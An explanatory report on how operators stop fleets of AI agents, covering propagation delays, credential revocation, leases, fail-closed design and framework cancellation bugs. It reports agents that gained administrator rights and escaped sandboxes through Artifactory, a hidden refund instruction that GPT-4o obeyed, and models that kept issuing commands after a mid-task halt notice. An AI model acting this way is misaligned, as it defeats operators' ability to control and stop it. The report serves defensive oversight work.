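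If another company hosts the model, the operator may be unable to cut off inference immediately. It should then start by cutting access at the network and the gateway, which it controls, and call the model's provider while those cuts take effect.

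## How long a stop order takes to reach every instance

No way of cutting off agents stops a whole fleet at once. In June, Willison's script was still getting answers from Fable more than an hour after Anthropic announced the suspension. An operator planning a stop needs to know what causes such delays and how much the agents can do before the stop reaches them.

### The parts of the delay

Suppose the travel company stops its agents by changing a setting on a control server from "run" to "stop". Each harness reads the setting regularly and shuts down when it has changed. The propagation delay for Dana's agent then has five parts:

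| Part | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | The control server copies the new setting to the company's other sites | 2 seconds |
| Cached setting | A nearby server keeps giving out its old copy until the copy expires | Up to 10 seconds |
| Next check | The harness reads the setting every 30 seconds | Up to 30 seconds |
| Current step | The harness waits for a model response or tool call to end | Up to 40 seconds |
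| Grace period | The harness saves the agent's work before exiting | Up to 20 seconds |

These delays add up to 102 seconds in the worst case. Checking every 5 seconds instead of every 30 would save at most 25 seconds, so it's worth finding the longest delay before trying to shorten any.

The delay has a sixth part, the remaining life of the agent's token, which runs at the same time as the other five. Suppose the company also stops renewing Dana's airline token, which has 12 minutes left. The agent can no longer buy tickets as soon as either its harness stops or its token expires. For most instances the harness stops first, so the token hardly matters. An instance that never gets the order can keep buying tickets until its token expires.

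Agents that sleep between tasks can go much longer without checking. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, wakes its agents every 30 minutes by default, according to *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026). An agent that goes to sleep just before a stop order does nothing for almost 30 minutes, but it may then act on its old instructions. Its harness has to read the setting when the agent wakes, before sending any request to the model.

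### Pushing the order or polling for it

With *polling*, each instance checks the current setting at regular intervals. A stop order is equally likely to arrive at any point between two checks, so it waits half the interval on average and the full interval at most. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a gateway that checks for revoked permissions every 5 seconds, so a revocation should wait 2.5 seconds on average for the next check and 5 seconds at most.

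In a large fleet, some instances will always have checked for orders just before the stop order was issued, so the last ones stop only after nearly the full polling interval. Shorter intervals create more traffic. If 5,000 instances poll every 30 seconds, they send the control server about 167 requests a second, and if they poll every second, they send 5,000.

Alternatively, the control server can *push* the order to every instance, which can be much faster. In pilot runs at three sites, Zhan and colleagues received confirmation of 99 per cent of control commands within about a third of a second, although the busiest site in their main runs needed up to 2.3 seconds. But the server has to know where every instance is, and an instance that is disconnected when the server sends the order will miss it, whereas with polling it would find the order at its next successful check.

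Many systems therefore both push and poll. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) discusses an early example, the Andrew file system, whose server told workstations when a file they had copied was out of date. A workstation that missed a notice could go on using the old copy, so each workstation also polled every ten minutes to limit how long this could last. The travel company could likewise push a stop order and have its instances keep polling every 30 seconds in case they miss it.

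A successful push can also be misleading when the order passes through an intermediary. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, split the withdrawal of an agent's permission into six stages:

1. The issuer records that it has withdrawn the permission.
2. The issuer's system queues a message about it.
3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver stores the message durably.
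5. Every gateway that the receiver serves starts refusing the permission.
6. No forbidden action takes effect.

The researchers tested this on 16 cloud servers. Two receivers each passed revocations to four gateways, and the researchers blocked only the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every message, so the revocation appeared completely successful to the issuer. Its four gateways kept accepting calls, and 112 of the 225 test calls took effect in every round.

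The proportion has no wider significance because the researchers assigned exactly 112 calls to those four gateways, and the experiment does not measure how often such faults occur. But the issuer had the same evidence whether the revocation worked or failed, so an operator who checks only the acknowledgement cannot tell whether it worked. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a live agent choosing its own actions, the working gateways refused all 31 of its later calls. With the fault in place, the agent made 344 more calls, of which 145 changed a file or a database. The travel company should count a gateway as closed only when the gateway itself confirms it, and should still watch the airline's records for new bookings.

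### Counting the actions taken in the meantime

The damage that a delay allows depends on how many agents there are and how fast they act:

expected actions after the order = number of instances × actions per second per instance × mean delay in seconds

Suppose a company runs 5,000 agents that each act once every 20 seconds, so the fleet takes 250 actions a second. If the agents poll for a stop order every 30 seconds and stop as soon as they see it, the mean delay is 15 seconds and the fleet takes about 3,750 actions after the order is issued. Each second added to the mean delay, whether by a cache or a slow tool call, means 250 more actions.

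Now suppose that the order cannot reach 2 per cent of the agents, and that these have just renewed tokens that last 15 minutes.

| | Instances | Mean delay | Further actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that get the order | 4,900 | 15 seconds | 3,675 |
| Agents that don't | 100 | 900 seconds | 4,500 |
| Whole fleet | 5,000 | 32.7 seconds | 8,175 |

The 100 unreachable agents take more actions than the other 4,900 combined. With these delays, unreachable agents account for most of the actions whenever the order fails to reach more than about 1.6 per cent of the fleet. Polling twice as often would prevent about 1,840 actions, while halving the life of the tokens would prevent 2,250. An operator who used the typical delay of about 15 seconds in the formula instead of the mean would underestimate the total by more than half.

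The formula treats all actions alike, though one bad payment can matter more than a thousand fare searches. It also assumes that the number of instances and their speed stay the same after the order. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping how many subagents can run at once and how often they can call outside services. These caps limit the number of instances and their speed even when nobody can shorten the delay. If a gateway let each agent act only once a minute, all the totals above would fall by two-thirds.

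*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) also multiplies an agent's rate of action by the delay before it stops, in order to compare ways of withdrawing a permission. In one simulation, an agent acts 100 times per unit of time after losing its permission. It takes 500 actions if a pushed message needs five units to arrive, 2,400 if the agent has to wait for its next check, and 6,000 if its credential remains valid for another 60 units. These totals are mostly multiplication, so the simulation checks the arithmetic but doesn't provide evidence about real systems.

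In another of Parakhin's simulations, a monitor detects that an agent has started behaving strangely and withdraws its permission. Agents that poll take about 11 more actions before stopping, while agents that wait for a pushed message take 108. The polling agents' next check happened to come about two units of time after the revocation, while the pushed message took ten to arrive. Pushing is faster only if the message arrives before the next poll.

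### How long a revoked credential keeps working

A realistic lifetime for a token is fifteen minutes, the shortest that AWS allows for the temporary credentials used in *Sovereign Execution Broker*. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept it until it expires, even if the issuer has stopped renewing it.

A deleted credential can keep working for a time, because a large cloud provider keeps copies of its records on many servers and the deletion reaches them at different times. Leon measured this delay at Google Cloud for *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, an article for the security company Aikido. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify itself. In ten trials over two days, Leon created a key, deleted it, and then sent three to five requests a second with it until Google had accepted none for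 several minutes.

The keys worked for between about 8 and 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of around 16. Google refused requests at an uneven rate during that time. One minute after deletion, 79 per cent of requests succeeded in one trial and 5 per cent in another. Leon also ran five trials from machines in three regions. Over the full period, a median of 22 per cent of requests from the Asian machine succeeded, against about 49 per cent from the American and European ones. If each attempt had the same chance of success, a program retrying from Asia would get through after four or five attempts on average.

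Other credentials were much faster:

| Credential | Time it kept working after deletion |
|---|---|
| Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes |
| New type of key for Gemini, Google's AI model | About 1 minute |
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds |
| AWS access key | 4 seconds |

Leon cites earlier work by Eduard Agavriloae for the AWS figure. Google's service account keys identify programs rather than people, so they are a natural choice for agents. The difference between 5 seconds and 23 minutes within one company suggests that the longer delay results from the system's design and isn't unavoidable for a provider of that size. Google closed Leon's report as "won't fix". As Leon understands it, Google considers the delay a known property of the system, not a security problem.

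Leon's sample is small, and with more frequent requests Leon might have found servers that accepted the key for even longer. Leon advises treating the deletion of a Google API key as a 30-minute operation. For the travel company, deleting such a key would then be no faster than letting a 15-minute token expire. The result is also awkward to confirm, because Google's console groups requests made with any deleted key under one label. An operator who sees refused requests there can't tell whether they come from the fleet or from a forgotten program with a different key.

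Agavriloae found that an AWS key could still create new credentials in the four seconds after it was deleted, and deleting the key does not remove those credentials. Zhu and Wang (2026) argue more generally in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that revoking a token can leave in place both credentials derived from it and work that a service has already accepted. After deleting a key, the operator should therefore look for credentials created just before and just after the deletion.

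### Leases

All the methods so far require an order to reach an instance, a gateway or the servers that check credentials. Like the proposed licenses for processors, a *lease* is a permission that expires unless someone renews it. An instance that receives no renewal has to stop, even if no order reaches it.

Gray and Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 for a problem with shared files. A workstation runs faster if it keeps its own copy of a file, but the copy may go out of date without the workstation knowing. Their solution works as follows:

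1. The server sends the file with a lease of, say, ten seconds. During that time it will not let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval.
2. The workstation can use its copy for ten seconds without asking again.
3. After that, it has to renew the lease before using the copy.
4. When someone wants to change the file, the server stops granting leases on it and asks the current holders to approve. If a holder doesn't answer, the server waits for that lease to expire and then makes the change.

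The fourth step is the useful one for stopping agents. The server needs no answer from a workstation that has crashed or lost its connection, because it can wait until the workstation's right to use the copy expires. If the server itself crashes and loses its list of leases, it can wait for the longest period it ever grants, after which all the old leases will have expired.

Using records of file access from a working system, Gray and Cheriton estimated that even a ten-second lease would cut the traffic needed to keep workstations' copies of files current to a tenth of what it would be if the workstations checked at every access. For files that every machine used, they suggested that the server broadcast renewals to all machines at once and leave out any file it was about to change. A fleet operator could similarly stop a group of agents by leaving it out of the next renewal, without sending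 a message to each agent or receiving thousands of replies at once.

If the 5,000 agents can act only while they hold a 60-second lease, the 100 that the order can't reach will take at most 300 further actions (100 × 60 ÷ 20) instead of 4,500. If they renew every 30 seconds, they will have 45 seconds left on average when the order goes out, enough for about 225 actions. The 15-minute token in the earlier example was also a lease, but a longer one.

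An expired lease is evidence that an agent has stopped only if something outside the model enforces the lease. Zhu and Wang argue that an operator should never treat a timeout as proof that an agent's authority has ended. In their scheme, a stop is complete, not complete, or, whenever evidence is missing, indeterminate. If the airline refuses requests without a current lease, the travel company knows that no new request will succeed after 60 seconds. If only the harness checks the lease, the company relies on every harness to work properly, including those it can no longer contact. A request that the harness sent in the last second of the lease may also arrive after the lease has expired.

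If an agent's clock runs slow or the server's clock runs fast, the agent will continue after its lease has expired by the server's clock. Gray and Cheriton point out that the opposite errors, a fast clock at the lease holder or a slow one at the server, only make the holder renew sooner than it needs to.

The remedy is to make the agent's side stop early. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) has each machine count its lease from when it sent the renewal request and subtract a safety margin. Suppose Dana's harness requests a 60-second lease at 12:00:00, the reply arrives three seconds later, and the margin is two seconds. The harness stops at 12:00:58 by its own clock. The server can't have granted the lease before the harness requested it, so the server counts the lease as ending 60 seconds after the request or later. Even if the harness's clock runs 1 per cent slow, the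 harness stops after 58.6 actual seconds. The system also uses a clock that only counts forward, because someone could extend a lease by setting an ordinary clock back.

**Limits on the number of actions.** A 60-second lease allows a normal agent in this fleet three actions, but a malfunctioning agent acting ten times a second could take 600. Parakhin proposes credentials that expire after a fixed number of uses. In the simulation where a 60-unit credential allowed 6,000 actions, a credential limited to 50 uses would have allowed only 50 however fast the agent acted.

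Slow agents could take more actions with a 50-use limit than with the 15-minute tokens, since the 100 unreachable agents could take 5,000 actions in total. A lease that ends after 60 seconds or ten actions, whichever comes first, limits both fast and slow agents. Neither limit controls which actions an agent takes, and Parakhin acknowledges that a hostile agent could save its remaining uses for the most harmful ones. The simulations had at most ten agents, so they don't test whether a service could renew credentials this often for thousands.

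### Failing closed and failing open

With leases, the fleet needs a working lease service all the time, not just in an emergency. If the service is down for ten minutes, all 5,000 agents stop within the first minute, and about 139,000 actions have to wait. A system *fails closed* if it stops when it can't reach the service that controls it, and *fails open* if it carries on.

An ordinary polling harness often fails open unintentionally. If it read "run" at its last check and the next check gets no answer, it keeps running. Changing the setting therefore can't stop a fleet of these harnesses while the control server is down. The gateway in *Sovereign Execution Broker* fails closed instead. Its copy of the current setting expires after 5 seconds, and it then refuses every request until it can get a new one. Because the gateway also polls every 5 seconds, there is almost no slack, and one slow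 reply could block healthy work.

A longer lease gives more slack but weakens the stop. If agents renew every 30 seconds, the trade-off looks like this:

| Length of lease | Most actions by 100 unreachable agents | Longest outage that stops no agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 300 | 30 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 1,500 | 4½ minutes |
| 15 minutes | 4,500 | 14½ minutes |

Failing closed also means that anyone who can cut the connection to the control service can halt every agent that depends on it. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), which proposes a system that fails closed, acknowledges this risk and recommends several independent connections and a backup of the service in another region. The travel company could run three lease servers in different places and let an agent renew its lease with any of them. But a stop order would then have to reach all three, because a server that missed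 it would keep renewing the agents' leases.

Failing open has a worse weakness if the agents themselves may be the problem. An agent that resists being stopped, or an attacker who has taken one over, can keep it running just by blocking its connection to the control server. If the system fails closed, blocking the connection stops the agent. The July agents gained administrator rights over a service that their whole test environment depended on, so agents could plausibly interfere with a control server.

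The choice can differ by action. *A Deterministic Security Runtime* lets an agent without a lease take reversible actions but not irreversible ones. During an outage, Dana's agent could keep comparing hotels, but purchases would have to wait. This depends on a good list of what counts as reversible. Creating a folder in Artifactory would probably have been on that list, but the July agents used folders to coordinate their attack.

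*AuthGuard-R* (2026) takes a narrower approach for robots controlled by a language model. When the service that approves actions fails, the robot refuses ordinary tasks but can still carry out a few emergency actions, such as stopping its motion, releasing a dangerous force or calling for human help. People approve these actions in advance under a separate policy. For the travel company, a similar list might let an agent warn staff that a customer has paid for a flight but has no room. A fleet that spends money or changes other people's systems should probably fail closed by default, with a short list of exceptions like these.

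### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

A 2025 outage at Google involved fast distribution, a slow off switch and a check that failed closed. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report in full. Ventrata is a Google customer whose online checkout stopped working properly on the day of the outage.

Every request to a Google Cloud service passes through Service Control, which checks that the customer has permission and hasn't exceeded its quota. On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check, and the code for it contained a fault. Google released the code region by region as a precaution, but the faulty part didn't run during the release because no policy used the new check yet.

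At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, someone at Google inserted a policy change with unintended blank fields. Google's database copied it to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again, so customers' requests failed around the world.

Google had built an off switch, which its engineers call a "red-button", for the new check. They were investigating within 2 minutes and knew the cause within 10. Preparing the switch took about 15 more minutes, and distributing it to every region took about another 15. The order to disregard the bad instruction therefore reached every region about 40 minutes after the start, although the instruction itself had spread in seconds. In 40 minutes, a fleet of 5,000 agents taking a combined 250 actions a second would take 600,000 actions. An operator who measures delay only from the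 moment the order goes out would leave out the first 25 minutes, which is more than half of the total.

Services took longer to recover. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) reposts Google's preliminary times, which show that every region except us-central1 was back to normal by 12:48 pm, about two hours after the start. In us-central1, one of Google's larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read. Google's programs lacked randomized exponential backoff, in which each program waits longer after each failure and adds a random delay so that the programs don't all retry together. Engineers had to limit how many copies could start and send some of the traffic to other databases. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. A fleet of agents that restarts after a pause can overload its own services in the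 same way.

Google plans two changes that would be reasonable for quotas but bad for stop orders. It wants Service Control to fail open, so that requests continue when a check breaks. For quotas, this may let some customers use more than their share for an hour, which is much less harmful than a worldwide outage, but a stop check that failed open would let a dangerous fleet keep running. Google also wants to spread new data gradually, so that it has time to notice mistakes. If a company sent stop orders this way, most of its agents would still be running while it checked that the order was valid in the first few regions.

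The travel company could let changes to prices, quotas and permissions spread slowly through the usual system and send stop orders through a separate channel. That channel would carry only a list of groups to stop, in a fixed format, and the company would test it regularly with real instances. Regular tests matter because Google's faulty code sat unused in every region for two weeks before anything triggered it, and the code that handles a stop order may sit unused for years.

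The channel also needs to run on different infrastructure from the fleet. Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had taken down its status page too. Some customers lost their monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud, and couldn't see which of their own systems were still working.

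## Software that keeps acting after a stop order

A stop order can reach a harness immediately and still fail, even when the model would have complied. Most developers build their harness on a *framework*, a library of ready-made code for running agents, and rely on its controls to ask a person for approval, cancel a run or set a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these controls in six open-source frameworks. In all six, at least one action went ahead after an operator would have expected it to stop.

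### Four conditions for a real stop

Khan starts from what an operator would expect of a run, meaning one agent's work on one task:

1. While the run waits for a person's approval, no consequential action takes effect.
2. An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
3. Resuming the run does not repeat any action.
4. After the software reports a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from the run takes effect.

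An action takes effect when the tool can no longer take it back, for example when the tool sends the request that captures a payment. An agent can therefore keep computing after a stop without breaking any of these conditions.

No framework formally guarantees all these conditions. Khan infers them from the names of the controls and from documentation such as LangGraph's, which describes pausing the whole program, not just one branch. Khan therefore calls the failures a mismatch with expectations and leaves each framework's maintainers to decide which are bugs.

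For each condition, Khan wrote the smallest program that could break it and decided beforehand what would count as a failure. Khan used plain functions instead of a model, so the results could not be explained by a model resisting the stop order. Each simulated action added a line to a log when it took effect. In the table, "yes" means the failure occurred.

| Framework and version | Parallel action during an approval pause | Action repeated on resume | Action after cancellation | Action after a reported timeout |
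|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes in a worker thread, no in asynchronous code | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes in a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes in a worker thread, no in asynchronous code | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes in a worker thread, no in asynchronous code | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No such control | Not tested | Yes in a worker thread | No, but the report comes only after the action |
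| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Khan worked alone and also designed a remedy for these failures, so an independent repeat would be valuable. It should be easy, because the programs are small and gave the same results in at least three computing environments. The tests cover only frameworks that anyone can run on their own machine, so they can't show whether the hosted agent services that large companies sell have the same faults.

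### An action goes ahead during the approval pause

Suppose the travel company requires its staff to approve every flight that an agent buys:

1. The model asks for two actions in one turn, buying Dana's flight and booking a non-refundable hotel room.
2. The framework starts both at the same time.
3. The flight purchase reaches the approval request and pauses.
4. The hotel booking has no approval request of its own, so it goes through.
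5. Staff see a paused run, notice that the dates are wrong and reject the flight. Dana now has a room for the wrong dates.

This failure occurred in all five frameworks that can request approval before an action. A faster answer would not help, because the parallel action finishes before anyone receives the request. In one demonstration, the parallel action sent a real web request, which arrived 512 milliseconds before the rejection.

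Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find out how far the problem extends. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request went ahead during the pause. The pause held back all 331 parallel actions due in later steps and all 363 actions that depended on the approval.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the approval was for. The company asked to approve flights, and the framework held the flight. But an operator who sees "paused" during an emergency will probably assume the agent has stopped spending money. The company could require approval for hotels as well. That should hold both actions, although frameworks have also had trouble handling two approvals at once.

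### Resuming a run repeats an action

LangGraph divides a program into *nodes*, blocks of code that it runs as a unit. Suppose one node handles Dana's whole booking:

1. The node books the hotel.
2. It asks staff to approve the flight, and the run pauses.
3. Staff approve.
4. LangGraph starts the node again from the top, which books a second room.
5. The approval request now returns the stored answer, and the agent buys the flight.

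LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, warns in its documentation that "any code before the interrupt runs again". An answer on its forum, under the title *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, says this is intentional and that the code has no supported way to detect that it is resuming, so the node can't simply skip the hotel booking the second time. The developer can move the booking to after the approval, or put it in a separate task whose result LangGraph stores.

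Three of the other frameworks passed this test because they keep the results of completed work. Khan's follow-up study, *Resume Means Resume* (2026), describes a limit to LlamaIndex's pass. The framework keeps completed steps, but according to its documentation, when a step pauses to wait for an answer, the code before the pause runs again.

The follow-up also tested what happens after a sudden kill. LangGraph 1.2.9 repeated work it had already recorded as complete. CrewAI 1.15.2 did the same when Khan restored a run from a checkpoint, contrary to its documentation. An operator who kills a fleet and later resumes it may therefore cause the agents to repeat purchases.

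One approval can also trigger an action several times. A company that runs several copies of its server for reliability might deliver the same approval to more than one of them. When Khan had several processes resume one paused run at once, every process carried out the approved action in 36 of 40 test configurations. With two processes on separate machines, the action happened twice in all ten trials. Khan's fix is an optional check in the shared database that lets one process continue and refuses the others before any code runs.

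### A tool call outlives the cancellation

Suppose staff cancel Dana's run while a tool is checking the final price of her flight:

1. The framework had started the tool in a *worker thread*, a separate line of execution inside the same process.
2. On receiving the cancellation, the framework stops waiting for the thread and reports that it has cancelled the run.
3. The thread keeps running, because the cancellation did not reach it.
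4. It finishes checking the price and buys the ticket.

All five Python frameworks failed this test. Three of them passed when Khan wrote the same tool as *asynchronous* code, which hands back control whenever it has to wait and so gives the framework a chance to stop it. In LangGraph.js, a JavaScript framework, even asynchronous code kept running. Whether the cancel button works can therefore depend on how a programmer wrote one tool, and the operator's screen doesn't show how it was written.

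In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) checked a self-built desktop harness against 30 requirements, and it failed 14 of them, including the one on stopping. After a stop, the status changed to "aborted" at once, but a 30-second command kept running and completed its side effect in all three trials. If someone clicked "Allow" on an old approval request after the stop, that step still ran.

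Killing the whole process also ends its threads, but the operator loses whatever the framework hadn't saved. In *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, another discussion on LangChain's forum, a respondent explains that LangGraph saves progress only between steps. A step cancelled halfway will therefore run again on resume. The respondent did not know of any official way to force a running graph to stop.

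A worker process can cause similar trouble if it freezes and another worker takes over its run. According to a third forum post, *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL*, the first worker can later wake up and write to the run's saved state. The post describes an attempt to stop such writes by raising an error, but the error silently disappeared in 28 of 56 configurations. It proposes a standard test that storage software must pass by visibly rejecting the old worker's writes.

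### An action completes after its timeout

Suppose the travel company gives each purchase ten seconds:

1. The airline is slow, and after ten seconds the harness reports a timeout.
2. The thread that is buying the ticket keeps waiting for the airline.
3. The model receives an error and tries again.
4. The first purchase goes through at 12 seconds and the second at 15, so Dana has two tickets.

Khan tested only the late purchase, not the retry that makes it expensive. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan imposed one from outside, and the action still took effect after the deadline. CrewAI reports the timeout only once the action has finished, so the caller waits past the deadline for a purchase that the timeout was meant to prevent. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt. This is the least misleading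 of these designs, since the developer finds out immediately that the limit would not work.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) examines whether agents repeat an action that succeeded but whose confirmation was lost. The most capable models usually checked whether the action had gone through before repeating it, partly because their instructions told them to act exactly once. But a check can mislead an agent when the action is still in progress. For example, an airline will correctly report that a customer has no ticket while the first purchase is still being processed. Agents with a check that missed such delayed actions did worse than agents with no check, because they trusted it instead of asking for help.

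The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that stays the same on every attempt, so that the airline can recognize the second request as a repeat. The agents in the study used keys when a tool offered them, but tools offered them for only two of the eleven kinds of write that needed one. Some harnesses also retry failed requests automatically, without notifying the model. If those requests have no key, every lost confirmation results in a duplicate write.

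Better record-keeping can't solve this alone, according to lecture slides from UT Austin, because no single transaction can cover both the company's database and the outside service. If the harness records a ticket purchase before making it, a crash can leave a record of a ticket that doesn't exist. If it buys the ticket first, a crash can leave a ticket with no record. The slides recommend giving each action a permanent ID and, after a restart, looking it up at the service before doing anything else.

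### How often the approval leak matters

The approval leak can occur only when a model requests several actions at once. Khan gave five models ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted the runs in which a model put a consequential action in the same turn as a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did so in 14 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent. Rates varied widely between tasks, and GPT-4o's ranged from zero on some to 75 per cent on a clean-up task.

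Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama at first seemed almost never to do it. Khan then removed the consequential action and found that they did not combine even two harmless lookups. The intermediary service Khan used to reach them might have been the cause, so Khan tried other routes, in two cases with newer versions of the model. The rate rose to 8 per cent for Llama 3.3 and 2 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but stayed at zero for DeepSeek. All these models are now fairly old, and newer ones may behave differently.

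Khan next connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three most susceptible tasks:

| Model | Runs | Runs in which an action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 300 | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 300 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 300 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 1,200 | 215 |

Every time a model produced the risky pattern, the action went ahead, because Khan's test program put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on a parallel one. A harness that attached the approval to the consequential action itself would have held that action and let only the lookup through. The 215 leaks therefore reflect how often these models trigger the fault in a program that has it, on tasks chosen to bring it out, and are not an estimate for ordinary use.

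Ordinary tasks rarely triggered this behavior. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. Neither model added a lookup in any of the 71 turns with a consequential action. GPT-4o combined two or more consequential actions in 9 of its 52 such turns, while Claude never did.

The kind of task seems to matter more than any caution by the model. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs that needed two separate consequential actions, such as publishing software and announcing it, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Many real jobs have this form, as do 45 of τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and 15 of its 50 airline tasks. Booking a trip with a flight and a hotel does too, so the low averages shouldn't reassure the travel company much.

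An attacker can also cause the pattern. Khan hid a refund instruction in a customer's message, and GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs. Across four models, this happened in 121 of 400 runs, and each time the refund went out while the program was waiting for approval.

### Thirteen public incidents

Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 reports of the same kinds of failure, from users of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex:

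- Six describe repeated work. One LangGraph.js user found that resuming a run restarted it from the beginning.
- Five describe trouble with parallel approvals, where the framework failed to keep several pending requests apart.
- Two concern cancellation. Part of a LangGraph program did not stop when its user cancelled it, and a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout.

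None of the five reports on parallel approvals describes an action going ahead while someone was still deciding whether to approve it. Khan considers that failure the most serious, but the only evidence for it is from Khan's own tests. Users may not notice it, or may blame the tool. The reports also can't show how common these failures are, because most come from LangGraph's tracker, which is the largest.

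Applications built on these frameworks add their own faults. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) lists one in OctoBot that let an approval resume the wrong run, and one in NVIDIA's NeMo that made a workflow's end unreachable. In another project, a limit on failed subagent attempts never took effect because the counter kept resetting to zero. The developers have fixed all three.

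LangGraph's maintainers have acknowledged part of the problem. One of them opened an issue about how a node with two pending approvals runs again after a person has answered only one. In July 2026 the issue was still open and classed as an enhancement, though by then the maintainers had merged a partial fix and closed three related bugs. Khan also reported that a crash while LangGraph is saving its progress can make it repeat finished actions on some machines but not others. Several developers reproduced this, and maintainers and users have proposed three fixes. Khan doesn't mention any reply from the maintainers to the study as a whole.

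The frameworks have since changed, and Zhan and colleagues reviewed the controls in later versions by reading their documentation and released code. In version 0.24.0 of OpenAI's framework, cancelling a run still did not stop synchronous tools, which run in worker threads. CrewAI 1.15.28 had a hook that ran before each tool call and could block it, but some errors in the hook let the call proceed. Zhan and colleagues did not repeat Khan's tests, so their review doesn't show whether the approval leak remains.

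The protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other also don't guarantee that cancelled work will stop. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool server that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, allows cancellation requests, but "success is not guaranteed".

### An external gate for every action

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a sturdier engine for long-running business processes that records each completed action. Temporal did not repeat actions when it resumed, but it had the other three problems, and its documentation contains no guarantee against them.

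Khan's own remedy is SoundGate, a small program that runs outside the framework. It is a gateway that remembers what each run has already done:

1. Before a tool acts, it sends the gate the run's ID, a key that names the action, such as "flight for order 2217", and whether the action needs approval.
2. The gate refuses if someone has cancelled the run or rejected the action, or if the gate has already released the same action in that run.
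3. If the action needs approval, the gate holds it until a person decides.
4. Otherwise the gate releases it, and only then does the tool act.

The framework can still start two actions at once or leave a thread running, but the gate now refuses the thread's request to buy a ticket. In Khan's tests, the gate blocked every failure in all six frameworks, and in the 1,200 live runs it reduced the leaks from 215 to zero. It holds Dana's hotel booking only if the company has marked hotel bookings as needing approval. If a harness makes up a new key for each attempt, the gate will let a repeated purchase through.

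The gate adds little delay. In 20 τ-bench conversations, it released all 20 legitimate writes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, with a maximum of 3.3. The conversations took more than half a minute. If the gate also saves each decision to disk, so that a crash can't erase it, the typical wait rises to between 7 and 11 milliseconds. In that mode it handled about 12,000 requests a second, far more than the 250 a second that the 5,000-agent fleet in the earlier example generates. If the gate goes down, every action waits.

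Cancellation at the gate applies to one run at a time, so an operator would have to cancel all 4,000 runs to stop the travel company's fleet. Any run missing from the register could continue, and an agent that restarts under a new run ID would have no record of the cancellation. The gate can't recall an action it has already released. It also treats the stages of a payment as separate actions, so if staff approve the authorization and then reject the charge, the authorization remains in place.

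This depends on every action passing through the gate. Connecting a tool takes about 20 lines of code, but the developer has to find every tool, and any they miss will bypass the gate. Llama sometimes requested tools that didn't exist, which shows how easily this could happen. A harness that tries to carry out such requests needs to send them through the gate too.

Khan therefore recommends that the operating system block all network traffic from the tools except to the gate. A tool that developers forgot to route through the gate then fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed. Khan's Linux version also restricts access to files and communication between programs, since a tool can act through those too. The network rule must have no other exceptions. In July, OpenAI's sandboxes could also reach Artifactory, and the agents got out through it.

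## Models that keep acting after a stop order

The failures Khan found came from ordinary software. Even when the harness works, a model may read a stop order and still produce another tool call. How often this happens depends on the model, the wording of the order and how far the agent is into its task.

### Asking an agent to leave and asking it to stop

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tests a standard notice that a server can show to agents, similar to the file websites use to ask search engine crawlers to stay out. When an agent connects, one version of the notice asks it to leave. Another version, the halt, tells an agent in the middle of a task to issue no more commands and report what it has done.

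Munirathinam tested the first version by having agents connect to a server to check its free disk space. For the halt test, Munirathinam gave agents a longer task, a health check of the server, and delivered the notice after their first or second command. An agent counted as stopping only if it issued no more commands.

| Model | Left when asked on connecting | Stopped when asked mid-task |
|---|---|---|
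| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

GPT-4o mini always left after the first notice but never obeyed the halt. Gemini was the most likely to ignore the first notice, yet it was the only one to obey the halt. Good behavior on connecting is therefore a poor guide to what an agent will do mid-task. A fifth model, Llama 3.3, registered the first notice in only 3 of 20 runs and never left.

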